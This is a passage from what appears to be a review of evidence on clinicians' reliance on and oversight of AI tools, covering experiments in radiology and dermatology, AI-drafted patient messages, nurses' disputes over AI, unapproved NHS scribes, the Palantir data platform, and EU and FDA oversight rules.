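Sánchez (2026), reviewing this literature in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or ones with weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The randomised evidence that AI improves detection in breast screening and colonoscopy is much stronger. His caution about the size of the harm seems right. There is less doubt about the direction of the effect, since the studies above used different tasks, countries and kinds of AI and all found clinicians drawn towards the wrong answer.

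### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Clinicians can also fail to use good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimated probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. On average, showing radiologists the history improved their accuracy, but showing them the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

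The radiologists' own estimates moved towards the AI's, so they had not ignored it. They did better when its prediction was confident and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own (automation neglect) and treating it as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

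A simplified version of their model shows how the two mistakes interact:

final odds = radiologist's own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^w

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its finding is in patients with the disease than in those without it. If that evidence is independent of the radiologist's own, the radiologist should give it a weight w of 1, and a smaller w is automation neglect.

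Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist has seen a shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. The AI then reports a finding that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. If the finding is based on something she has not seen, her odds should rise to 3 to 3, or 50%. With w = 0.5, she multiplies her odds by only about 1.7 and stops at 37%, which is too low. If the finding is based only on the shadow she already saw, it adds nothing and she should stay at 25%, so 37% is too high. With the same w, she trusts the AI too little in the first case and too much in the second.

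According to Agarwal and colleagues, automation neglect alone would still leave AI assistance beneficial, because discounted information is better than none. The second mistake allows the assistance to do harm. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This counts against assuming that the combination is the safe option. However, they measured accuracy by agreement with five senior radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test, and this measure would miss any errors the five shared.

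*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a more recent experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found automation neglect. Its estimates suggest that people give AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate. Perceived accuracy may partly explain why these participants differed from Biro's physicians, who trusted the AI. The task probably matters too, since a person who does nothing accepts the AI's output only when the AI has written the draft.

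### Both mistakes in the same doctors

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured over-acceptance and under-use in one group of 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. The physicians used CORA, a system that answers clinical questions and shows the passages it relied on. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their answer.

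Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table divides the 736 decisions by who was right at the start. The top and bottom rows were calculated by subtraction from the paper's totals, and the middle two are the paper's own counts.

| First answer and advice | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right, CORA right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
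| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Physician wrong, CORA wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The physicians accepted correct advice when they needed it 64% of the time and resisted bad advice 65% of the time. Under-use led to more errors, with 61 missed corrections against 17 right answers abandoned, because CORA gave the correct answer in 644 of the 736 decisions. A physician who always copied its answer would have scored 87.5%, about five points higher than these physicians did.

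Copying CORA's answers would also have let through all 92 of its errors. The physicians ended with the right answer on 31 of those (34%), close to the one-third of errors that Biro's physicians caught. Before seeing CORA's answers, they had been right on only 48 of the 92 (52%), so nearly half of its errors were on questions they had already got wrong. Seeing CORA's wrong answers lowered their accuracy on these questions from 52% to 34%.

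The citations were meant to help physicians tell good answers from bad. When CORA was wrong and physicians thought no citation supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one citation supported it, they kept their own in 8 of 23. Apparent support also raised the share of physicians who corrected their own mistake when CORA was right, from 34% to 77%. But a cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice when one didn't.

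The experiment did not randomise the citations, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians already inclined to accept the answer may have rated the cited passage more generously, so the rating could partly be a result of deference rather than its cause. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that 48 decisions are too few for a precise estimate.

Reliance on AI also changes over periods longer than the hour or so that most experiments last. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists reading 117,063 lung scans at a large academic health system that introduced AI to detect blood clots. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning its findings, and the researchers acknowledge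 that their data fit both explanations. Rejection rates also varied widely between individuals, with some radiologists rejecting half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

The same team recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts, a rough sign of interest. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of flagged clots. Those who hardly ever moved the cursor over alerts and those who did it most each agreed with 81%. These two groups rejected flagged clots at the same rate, but apparently one bypassed the alerts while the other examined them.

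### When checking takes longer than writing

Properly checking an AI's work uses up some of the time the AI is supposed to save. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes an analysis of more than 55,000 patient messages at a New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. Staff who saw an AI-drafted reply started from it 19.4% of the time. Their median response time was 24 seconds shorter when they used the draft (331 seconds) than when they wrote from scratch (355 seconds).

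*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 staff, who left about four drafts unused for every one they used. If the timings exclude the time staff spent glancing at unused drafts, six seconds on each would cancel the saving. The system also drafted replies to every message that needed none, and 80% of messages got no reply. Staff chose which drafts to use and may have picked the easy ones, which would make the drafts appear to save more time than they did.

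Other hospitals saved no time. In a Stanford pilot reported in HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024), 162 clinicians used 20% of drafts on average, and the time they spent reading and writing did not change. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians with drafts at the University of California San Diego spent longer reading and sent longer replies, while their reply time did not change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes that many clinicians felt less burdened even where the measured savings were inconsistent.

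Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) described an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations and warned that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. Sarah Preum, the computer scientist who co-led the study, did not want doctors "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes". In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft discussed her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

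*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 146,000 replies that clinicians wrote themselves rather than edited from drafts. The researchers used most of the replies to train models, then had the models draft replies to a few hundred messages. Another language model, which agreed with human experts 96% of the time, compared each draft with a clinician's reply and estimated what a clinician would have to add and delete. The study did not time clinicians editing drafts, which the Dartmouth researchers leave to future work.

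By this estimate, the best models would reduce a clinician's edits by 25% to 26%, while using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce them by 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects a clinician's preferred wording, which the measure counts the same as correcting a mistake. Questions missing from the models' drafts are more worrying, because omissions are hard to notice. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% for models without special adaptation.

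Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guessed that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of the content. He thought starting from scratch might be quicker if they had to edit 75%. If he is about right, even the best models are close to the point where a conscientious physician should ignore their drafts.

In a hypothetical example, a physician can write a reply to a message in four minutes. Checking an AI draft against the chart takes her three minutes and fixing it takes one and a half, so using the draft takes 30 seconds longer than writing the reply herself. She could stop opening the drafts, but if her colleagues do the same, the hospital has a system that nobody uses. Or she could spend 20 seconds skimming each draft and ten seconds changing a phrase, which would save three and a half minutes per message, or an hour and three-quarters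 over 30 messages a day. The same incentive exists whenever properly checking and editing a draft takes longer than doing the task without it. Drafts then save time only for physicians who skip the check, and a manager who compares physicians by time saved will rank the least careful one highest.

Drafts that are harder to verify make this worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to check independently.

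### Which way the experiments are likely to be wrong

Most of these studies are small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. Chance can push a result in either direction, although journals may be more willing to publish alarming results. Biro's study also used only four errors, and a different set, with a more obvious or subtler drug mistake, could have changed the result more than adding another 20 physicians would.

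The simulated setting probably makes clinicians look worse in some respects and better in others. No patient suffers if a participant is careless, and the participant has never met the patient. A family doctor who knows that a child has been drinking and urinating constantly for a week is more likely to spot a wrong reply than a volunteer reading about a fictitious child. But the volunteer has no patients waiting and no interruptions, which makes errors easier to catch. None of the studies measured either effect.

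Errors are also more common in these experiments than they are likely to be at work. Biro's team planted them in 22% of drafts, and the trial in Pakistan in half of its cases. In the Kenyan clinics, reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters. Someone who has just caught one bad answer will look harder at the next, so participants who meet errors this often should catch more of them than they would in practice. Experiments with scans can exaggerate even more how often there is something to find. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how prevalence affects radiologists, using a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. In the large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, the figure was five or six per thousand.

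Participants also know they are being watched, which made Norwegian nurses scan more drugs and probably makes physicians read more carefully. Chanda's team tried to limit this effect by not telling physicians that some of CORA's answers were wrong. But their procedure required physicians to commit to an answer first and then inspect every citation, which few would do in routine practice. Both steps should have made bad advice easier to resist, yet the physicians still gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 cases.

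## Surveys and workplace reports on refusal and unapproved AI use

In the experiments, every clinician received an AI output and was free to reject it. On a ward, a nurse may be unable to change the software's decision, and a doctor may be using a program her employer doesn't know about. Researchers, unions and journalists have learned about both situations mainly by asking staff, so their findings depend heavily on whom they asked and what those people risked by answering.

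### What nurses told AI Now

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real nurses. She arrives for a night shift she had asked not to work, after a week of failing to find anyone on the staff who could override the AI scheduling system. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI and spent part of the night looking for errors in AI-written chart summaries and orders. Each event presumably happened to a real nurse, but a composite can't show how many nurses are unable to find someone who can override such a system.

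Gelonghui's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six American states, and a workshop with about 60 nurses. The focus groups averaged two nurses each, which makes them closer to joint interviews. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States. Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital.

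They listed the AI tools that nurses encounter in a typical day, leaving out older risk scores that add up points by fixed rules. They then examined three in depth: Timpani, which schedules shifts; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and Epic's charting software. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

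The nurses' most specific complaints concern Timpani. They said it had assigned nurses six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly understaffed. HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital company, uses Timpani in more than 130 hospitals, according to *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Bloomberg story in El Financiero. HCA replied that nobody could judge the software by the opinions of 16 union members, and that it had saved nurse managers a lot of time.

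HCA is right that 16 people are too few to show how often the software fails. But its reply doesn't contradict the complaints, because a manager can save hours making a rota that still gives a nurse six shifts in a row. A more useful figure would be how often managers correct rotas before nurses work them.

A nurse who can't override a rota has not failed to oversee anyone's treatment, because a rota is not clinical advice. But staffing affects how much time nurses have for checks. In the Dutch barcode study, workarounds were much more common on wards with six or more patients per nurse.

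The AI Now Institute, which published the report, is a research organisation that campaigns on AI policy and calls its health research "action-oriented" in *Expanding our AI and healthcare portfolio*. In June 2026 Wells told a congressional subcommittee that gig nursing platforms were promoting legislation that undermined worker protections (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Senior Fellow Dr. Katie J. Wells Testifies before the House*, 2026). She and Park also deny that there is a shortage of nurses and blame cost-cutting for understaffed wards. The researchers and the participants' union were both already critical of how hospitals use AI, and nurses who like their hospital's software were less likely to be in the sample. The nurses who took part may still be describing their work accurately.

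### Union surveys and disputes

In May 2024, the union National Nurses United published a survey of more than 2,300 nurses. Among those whose workplaces used automated systems to predict patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs, 40% said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement, according to Advisory Board (2024).

Those nurses are deliberately given no way to correct the AI's output. A nurse may recognise that a score is wrong and still have to leave it for the next shift to read. She may, however, be free to treat the patient as she thinks best, even if that means going against the score.

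Euronews (2025) reported that the union had helped organise more than 20 demonstrations to demand a say in how hospitals use AI and protection from discipline when nurses disregard automated advice. The demand for protection doesn't prove that hospitals have punished anyone for disregarding advice. But a nurse who believes she could lose her job for rejecting advice, and never for accepting it, has a strong reason to accept it.

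Some of the bargaining has succeeded. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’*, a nurse said that some contracts now require hospitals to tell nurses when they introduce AI. This is a modest gain, but people can't oversee a system without knowing it is in use. The article also reports that nurses at 17 HCA hospitals had recently secured AI protections. According to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, limits on AI have also become an issue in nurses' strikes.

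The survey's best-known result is that 60% of the nurses who responded did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. With 2,300 responses, the margin of sampling error is only about two percentage points, but that does not account for self-selection. If 40% of all nurses distrusted their employer in this way, and they were 2.25 times as likely as other nurses to answer a union survey about it, the survey would report 60%. The union also has an interest in the result. Tech Policy Press' *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals* describes it as more critical of AI than other American unions, and it has long campaigned for minimum-staffing laws.

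Employers and staff describe the use of AI very differently. The University of California reports that nurses are at the centre of its decisions about AI, and a representative of its San Francisco hospitals said they did not impose nursing practices from the top down. Its example is a model that identifies emergency patients who are not at serious risk of sepsis, so that nurses can spend their time on those who are. This account is the university's own publicity. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports that call-centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente, another large health system, complained that AI and monitoring tools put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety.

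A dispute at Montefiore, a New York hospital group, was about jobs. Marilyn Shuler had worked there for almost 40 years, most recently in the department that checks whether patients need treatment and whether their insurance covers it. Prism's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026) reports that when she and 11 colleagues returned from a strike in February, they had to start using Datavant, a tool that speeds up sending patients' information to insurers. They had expected it only to help them. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that in July the New York State Nurses Association attributed the layoffs of 12 nurses directly to AI.

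This account comes from the nurses and the union, and people who fear for their jobs have a motive to find fault with the software. But if the account is right, the hospital removed the staff best placed to notice the software's mistakes.

### Note-taking tools the NHS had not approved

Clinicians can also bypass safeguards by using AI that their employer has not approved. This happened in England's health service with AI scribes, which it calls ambient voice technology. In April 2025 NHS England, which runs the service, urged doctors to use AI for note-taking, according to Pharmacy Business' *NHS warns doctors against use of unapproved AI software*. On 9 June its national chief clinical information officer warned that several non-compliant tools were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments,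 investigation reveals*. NHS organisations were to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet the standards, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*.

Headlines about doctors using unapproved software conflated two situations. In the first, a trust or practice adopts an AI scribe that falls short of national standards, but its managers know about the tool and can inspect its output, train staff or switch it off. In the second, a doctor uses an app on her own phone without telling anyone. The letter was mostly about the first, since it concerned suppliers approaching NHS organisations. A letter to managers does little to stop the second, which bypasses oversight more completely.

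SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent GPs, summarised the minimum requirements. A scribe that summarises consultations must have at least Class 1 medical device status. Before introducing one, the provider must assess its clinical safety and its effect on data protection. These checks, and most later ones, work only if the organisation knows about the tool.

| Safeguard | What happens when a doctor uses an app privately |
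|---|---|
| Medical device status | The doctor may never have looked it up |
| Clinical safety assessment | Nobody carries one out |
| Data protection assessment | Patients' words may go to a company with which the employer has no agreement |
| Training and local policy | The doctor teaches herself |
| Logs of edits and rejected drafts | Any log is on her phone or with the supplier |
| Incident reports | The error looks like her own |

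Suppose a GP records a consultation with an unapproved app on her phone and pastes its summary into the patient's record. The record shows only a note under her name. If the app has doubled a dose and a pharmacist notices, the practice will investigate it as one GP's prescribing or typing error. Five colleagues may be using the same app and getting the same kind of error, but nobody will connect the cases, and the supplier will not hear of them. An employer also misses a fault when a clinician silently corrects an approved tool, but in this case it doesn't know the tool is being used at all.

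The only remaining safeguard is the GP's reading of the summary. She may read it carefully, since she chose the app and is responsible for the note. But she probably chose the app to save time, and nobody can find out how well she checks the summary.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is for organisations and excludes people who use unauthorised applications outside their workplace's supervision. This leaves the clinicians with the fewest safeguards without national guidance on how to check what they file. The exclusion is understandable, because instructions for using a forbidden tool would look like permission.

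Some of them may not have known they were breaking a rule. Officials at the British Medical Association asked the NHS to help doctors choose safe products, which suggests a lack of information more than defiance. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* reports that NHS England has since opened a national registry in which suppliers show evidence of compliance. Suppliers certify themselves, so a listing is weaker evidence than an independent test. The tools' legal status still needed explaining a year after the warning, when NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a July letter written jointly with the medicines regulator, told trusts about new guidance on it.

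### Counting people who break a rule

"Widely used" gives little idea of how many clinicians were involved, and a survey would have difficulty producing a better estimate. Doctors who admit to putting patients' details into an unapproved app may be admitting to misconduct, so they have reason not to be frank, especially with an employer or regulator. A company that sells approved AI scribes would benefit from a high figure, because it would help sales. Even honest answers can be wrong, since many doctors won't know whether the app on their phone meets the standards.

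Researchers can reduce the fear of admitting to it with a method called randomised response. Each doctor privately rolls a die before answering. On a one she must answer yes, on a six she must answer no, and on any other number she tells the truth. Nobody can then tell what an individual yes means, but the total is still informative. If p is the true share of users,

share answering yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × p

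If 30% answer yes, p is 20%. The die adds noise, so at that level of use the survey would need about three times as many doctors to match the precision of a direct survey answered honestly. The survey also relies on doctors trusting the method, and some who roll a one will be reluctant to say yes to something they have never done.

The share of doctors who say they use unapproved AI tools when asked directly is best read as a minimum, because some users may not admit it. If 20% of doctors use these tools and half of them admit it, the survey result will be 10%, however many doctors it includes.

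### The Federated Data Platform

Whole organisations can also leave a system unused. NHS England bought the Federated Data Platform centrally, much as the Department of Health had bought NPfIT's record systems. The software brings together data held by different parts of the NHS, and some of its tools help hospitals schedule operations. The American company Palantir supplies it under a £330 million contract that began in 2024.

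On 2 November 2026 the Guardian reported that 29 trusts on NHS England's list of those "realising benefits" from Palantir's NHS data platform said it was not live or they used none of its applications. Stanciuc (2026), in *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting*, repeats a description of the official claims as "very misleading". The Guardian attributed that description to a senior health official, according to Bot Mutiny's *Palantir NHS Data Platform* (2026). NHS England counts 137 trusts as live and says nearly 140 report benefits.

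Medact, a medical charity that wants Palantir out of the NHS, obtained the replies through more than 100 freedom of information requests. That aim may have influenced which trusts received a request, but the trusts wrote their own answers.

Those answers include fewer refusals than the headlines suggest. Of the five trusts that Bot Mutiny quotes, only University Hospitals of North Midlands ruled the platform out, writing "We do not intend to roll it out in the future". Mersey Care had not yet gone live, Nottingham had not agreed a timetable, Epsom and St Helier was not using it "at the moment", and Kent and Medway had been busy with other priorities. None of the quoted replies mentions Palantir's reputation or a fault in the software. The replies give the trusts' positions, so they don't show whether any doctor, nurse or analyst had objected.

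The public objects largely to the supplier, Palantir. In September 2026 James Frith, the health innovation minister, told MPs that mistrust of the company was leading patients to opt out of sharing their data. Opt-outs had risen by about 60,000 in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*). By the end of that month 44,000 people had filed objections under data protection law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palantir NHS data platform*). Better software would not satisfy people who object to the company, and their objections are not evidence of whether the software works.

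Some NHS staff do object to the software. A group called NHS Analysts Together launched an open letter against the platform in May 2026. In openDemocracy's *We're NHS analysts organising together against Palantir. Here's why* (2026), its members write that they see the platform's flaws up close. Their job is to work with such data, so their criticism is closer to oversight than a patient's opt-out is. But they are organising against Palantir, which makes it hard to tell how they would judge the same software from another company. Colbert and Chowdhury's *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir* (2026) likewise combines arguments about the company, the contract and the product.

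*NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove* (Adshead, 2026) reports a finding by Foxglove, another campaign group, that about 30% of the English hospitals using the scheduling tools were carrying out fewer procedures than before. This is weak evidence of harm, because the number of operations at a hospital varies for many reasons, including strikes, staffing and building work. Some hospitals would have done fewer even if the tools had no effect. The figure also implies that about 70% were doing at least as many. A fair test would compare the hospitals using the tools with similar ones that had not adopted them.

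The contract has a break clause, and the government had until December 2026 to decide whether to continue, according to Radar Digital's *Palantir in the NHS* (2026). In mid-November, Colbert and Chowdhury wrote that the government reportedly still intended to extend the contract.

### Support for oversight, and what people do

Hardly anyone opposes human oversight when asked. The American Nurses Association calls it non-negotiable and wants nurses to have the final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant. Patients in the United States also want a person involved, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults reported in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools* (Heath, 2026). For diagnosis, though, respondents were uncomfortable with AI even if a human was checking it, so they seem to have less confidence in that check than many of the institutions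 that rely on it.

In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) questioned health workers whose wards had their AI system, AIFYA. It runs on a tablet and recommends care for newborns at public hospitals in rural western Kenya. Each recommendation links to the relevant page of the national guidelines. The health worker must acknowledge, modify or reject the recommendation before continuing, and the software logs the choice.

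Of the 33 staff who answered the survey, 26 (79%) rated human oversight of AI recommendations as very or extremely important, and 17 named relying too much on the technology as their main concern. Another 17 of the 50 people the researchers had trained did not answer. Depending on how they would have rated oversight, the share among all 50 could be anywhere from 52% to 86%. The survey team had also built the tool, which may have encouraged polite answers.

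Even if accurate, the 79% figure would measure only opinion. Respondents can easily call oversight important, and a nurse may have been thinking of a senior doctor's supervision, not her own. The clinicians at Penda might well have given the same answers, yet they at least partly followed most of the alerts that experts rated unsafe or inappropriate.

Specialists reviewed 118 of the newborn system's recommendations and found 88 correct, 18 partly correct and 12 incorrect. They found only five citations that did not support the recommendation, so for at least 25 of the 30 flawed recommendations, a health worker who followed the link to the guidelines would have found apparent confirmation. Many of the problems involved doses for extremely premature babies, for whom the general guidance needs adjustment.

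Kuria and colleagues did not assess whether staff accepted or carried out the recommendations. Since the software logs every choice, they could count how many of the 12 incorrect recommendations health workers modified or rejected. That count would be a better guide to oversight on those wards than the 33 ratings.

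## Rules that require oversight, and measures to make it happen

Hospital staff say that oversight matters, and the rules for clinical AI in Europe and the United States depend on it. Both sets of rules deal mainly with whether a clinician can review the AI's output, and neither requires a hospital to prove that anyone did.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, such as hospitals, which use them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article names automation bias, but requires providers only to enable overseers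 "to remain aware" of it. Awareness may not be enough, since faulty advice still misled the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Hospitals must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a hospital has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

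A hospital could do all this without anyone checking an output. Suppose it trains a radiologist, gives her the authority to overrule the AI and stores the logs, but she approves every result unread. The logs might show this if they include viewing times, but neither article requires the hospital to review them unless the provider's instructions do. A regulator could interpret "necessary support" to include time for checking, but the article does not mention time.

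The Act requires actual verification in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but the Act has no equivalent requirement for a diagnosis.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. Clinicians therefore face the errors that nobody else prevented, which are probably among the hardest to spot. An inspector could test compliance with little effort by reading training records, but would learn more by measuring how many errors staff catch. The Commission has to write guidelines on applying both articles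 and could specify in them what evidence it expects.

These duties do not yet apply. When Dennstädt and colleagues published their compliance guide in June 2026, the deadline was that August, and a survey they cite had found that only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the deadline, partly because technical standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

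A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The July regulation also softened the duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support their learning.

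The duties may never apply to most medical AI. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, from the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that a political agreement in May 2026 kept AI-enabled medical devices in the high-risk category. But *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that a separate proposal to simplify medical device law would exempt them from the high-risk requirements by default. Particular requirements would then apply only if the Commission reimposed them through a further legal act.

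### The FDA's condition of independent review

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software depends partly on whether a clinician is expected to review its advice. The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains when decision support is exempt from medical device rules. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines, and it must advise a health professional without directing or replacing her judgement. Its developer must also intend it to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

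To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and validated it. The output should include relevant information about the individual patient and list missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review and urgency increases automation bias. The same reasoning could apply to many non-urgent decisions. A family doctor could in principle take a week to choose a blood-pressure drug, but may have only ten minutes with the patient.

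The condition concerns what developers intend and disclose. According to the guidance, developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases". Such testing could show that clinicians can review a recommendation, but not that they do so on a working day. Disclosure can also mislead clinicians. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who thought a cited passage supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one.

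The FDA lists drug-interaction alerts among its examples of software that can be exempt. If the software meets all four conditions, the FDA does not have to examine it before it goes on sale, because prescribers are expected to examine each alert. Prescribers override most of these alerts, and the logs do not show whether they read them.

The FDA has not settled how to regulate devices based on generative AI, such as language models. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper's 26 questions cover topics including how to monitor products after they go on sale. An obligation to collect evidence that clinicians review the output would fit naturally into that monitoring.

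### Green's and Elish's objections

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, thinks rules like these are both inadequate and harmful. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what the policies expect, because they both defer to algorithms and overrule them in the wrong cases. He also argued that requiring oversight people cannot provide legitimises flawed algorithms. Officials can approve a system they might otherwise have rejected, and answer every objection by pointing to the human in the loop. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, before adopting it.

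The FDA's exemption resembles what Green objects to, since the prospect of review is part of the reason for regulating the software less. But his first claim is too strong for clinical AI. Physicians in the American and dermatology experiments were right in about a third of the cases the AI got wrong, and clinicians at Penda rejected 40% of unsafe alerts. That is poor protection, but it may be enough for a tool whose errors are rare and minor. Hospitals can't tell whether it is enough without measuring it, and few do. Green's demand for evidence before adoption therefore still holds, even if he is too pessimistic.

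In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over the system, and the technology keeps its reputation. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. The false diabetes diagnosis in London fits this pattern because the AI invented the diagnosis, but the official explanation was human error.

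Health providers have made a similar complaint to the FDA. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups would benefit from that arrangement, but they have a point. A developer can test a model on thousands of cases, while a doctor sees its errors one at a time. The doctor should still keep some responsibility, because she may be the only person able to notice that a summary does not match the patient, but she should not be blamed for missing an error if she had 20 seconds to find it.

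### The reply that oversight can be designed

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept much of this criticism in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They warn that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm and creates an illusion of control. They conclude that organisations should design oversight as deliberately as any other safety system. They define oversight as one or more people monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary. Its effectiveness depends on how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm, so a signature or a training certificate does not make it effective.

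Their framework separates the people who do a task with AI from the people who oversee it. In their example, an AI marks possible bleeding on brain scans. The radiologist or emergency doctor who uses it to make a diagnosis is doing the task. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, safety officers watch for a decline in the AI's performance, and the hospital sets aside time for the reviews. In most of the arrangements described in earlier sections, one clinician is expected to use the AI and oversee it at the same time.

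Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. In real time, someone corrects a single output before it does harm. At the systemic level, someone looks at many outputs together and retrains the AI or changes how staff work with it. At the compliance level, someone enforces laws and contracts. If a clinician misses an error in one letter, colleagues reviewing many letters may notice that it recurs, although too late for the first patient.

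The framework came out of a 2025 seminar and leaves some questions open. Hospitals can use it to describe who oversees what, but it does not show that hospitals that follow it catch more errors. It answers Green's objection only if hospitals then test the result and are willing to give up a tool that fails.

### A separate stage for review

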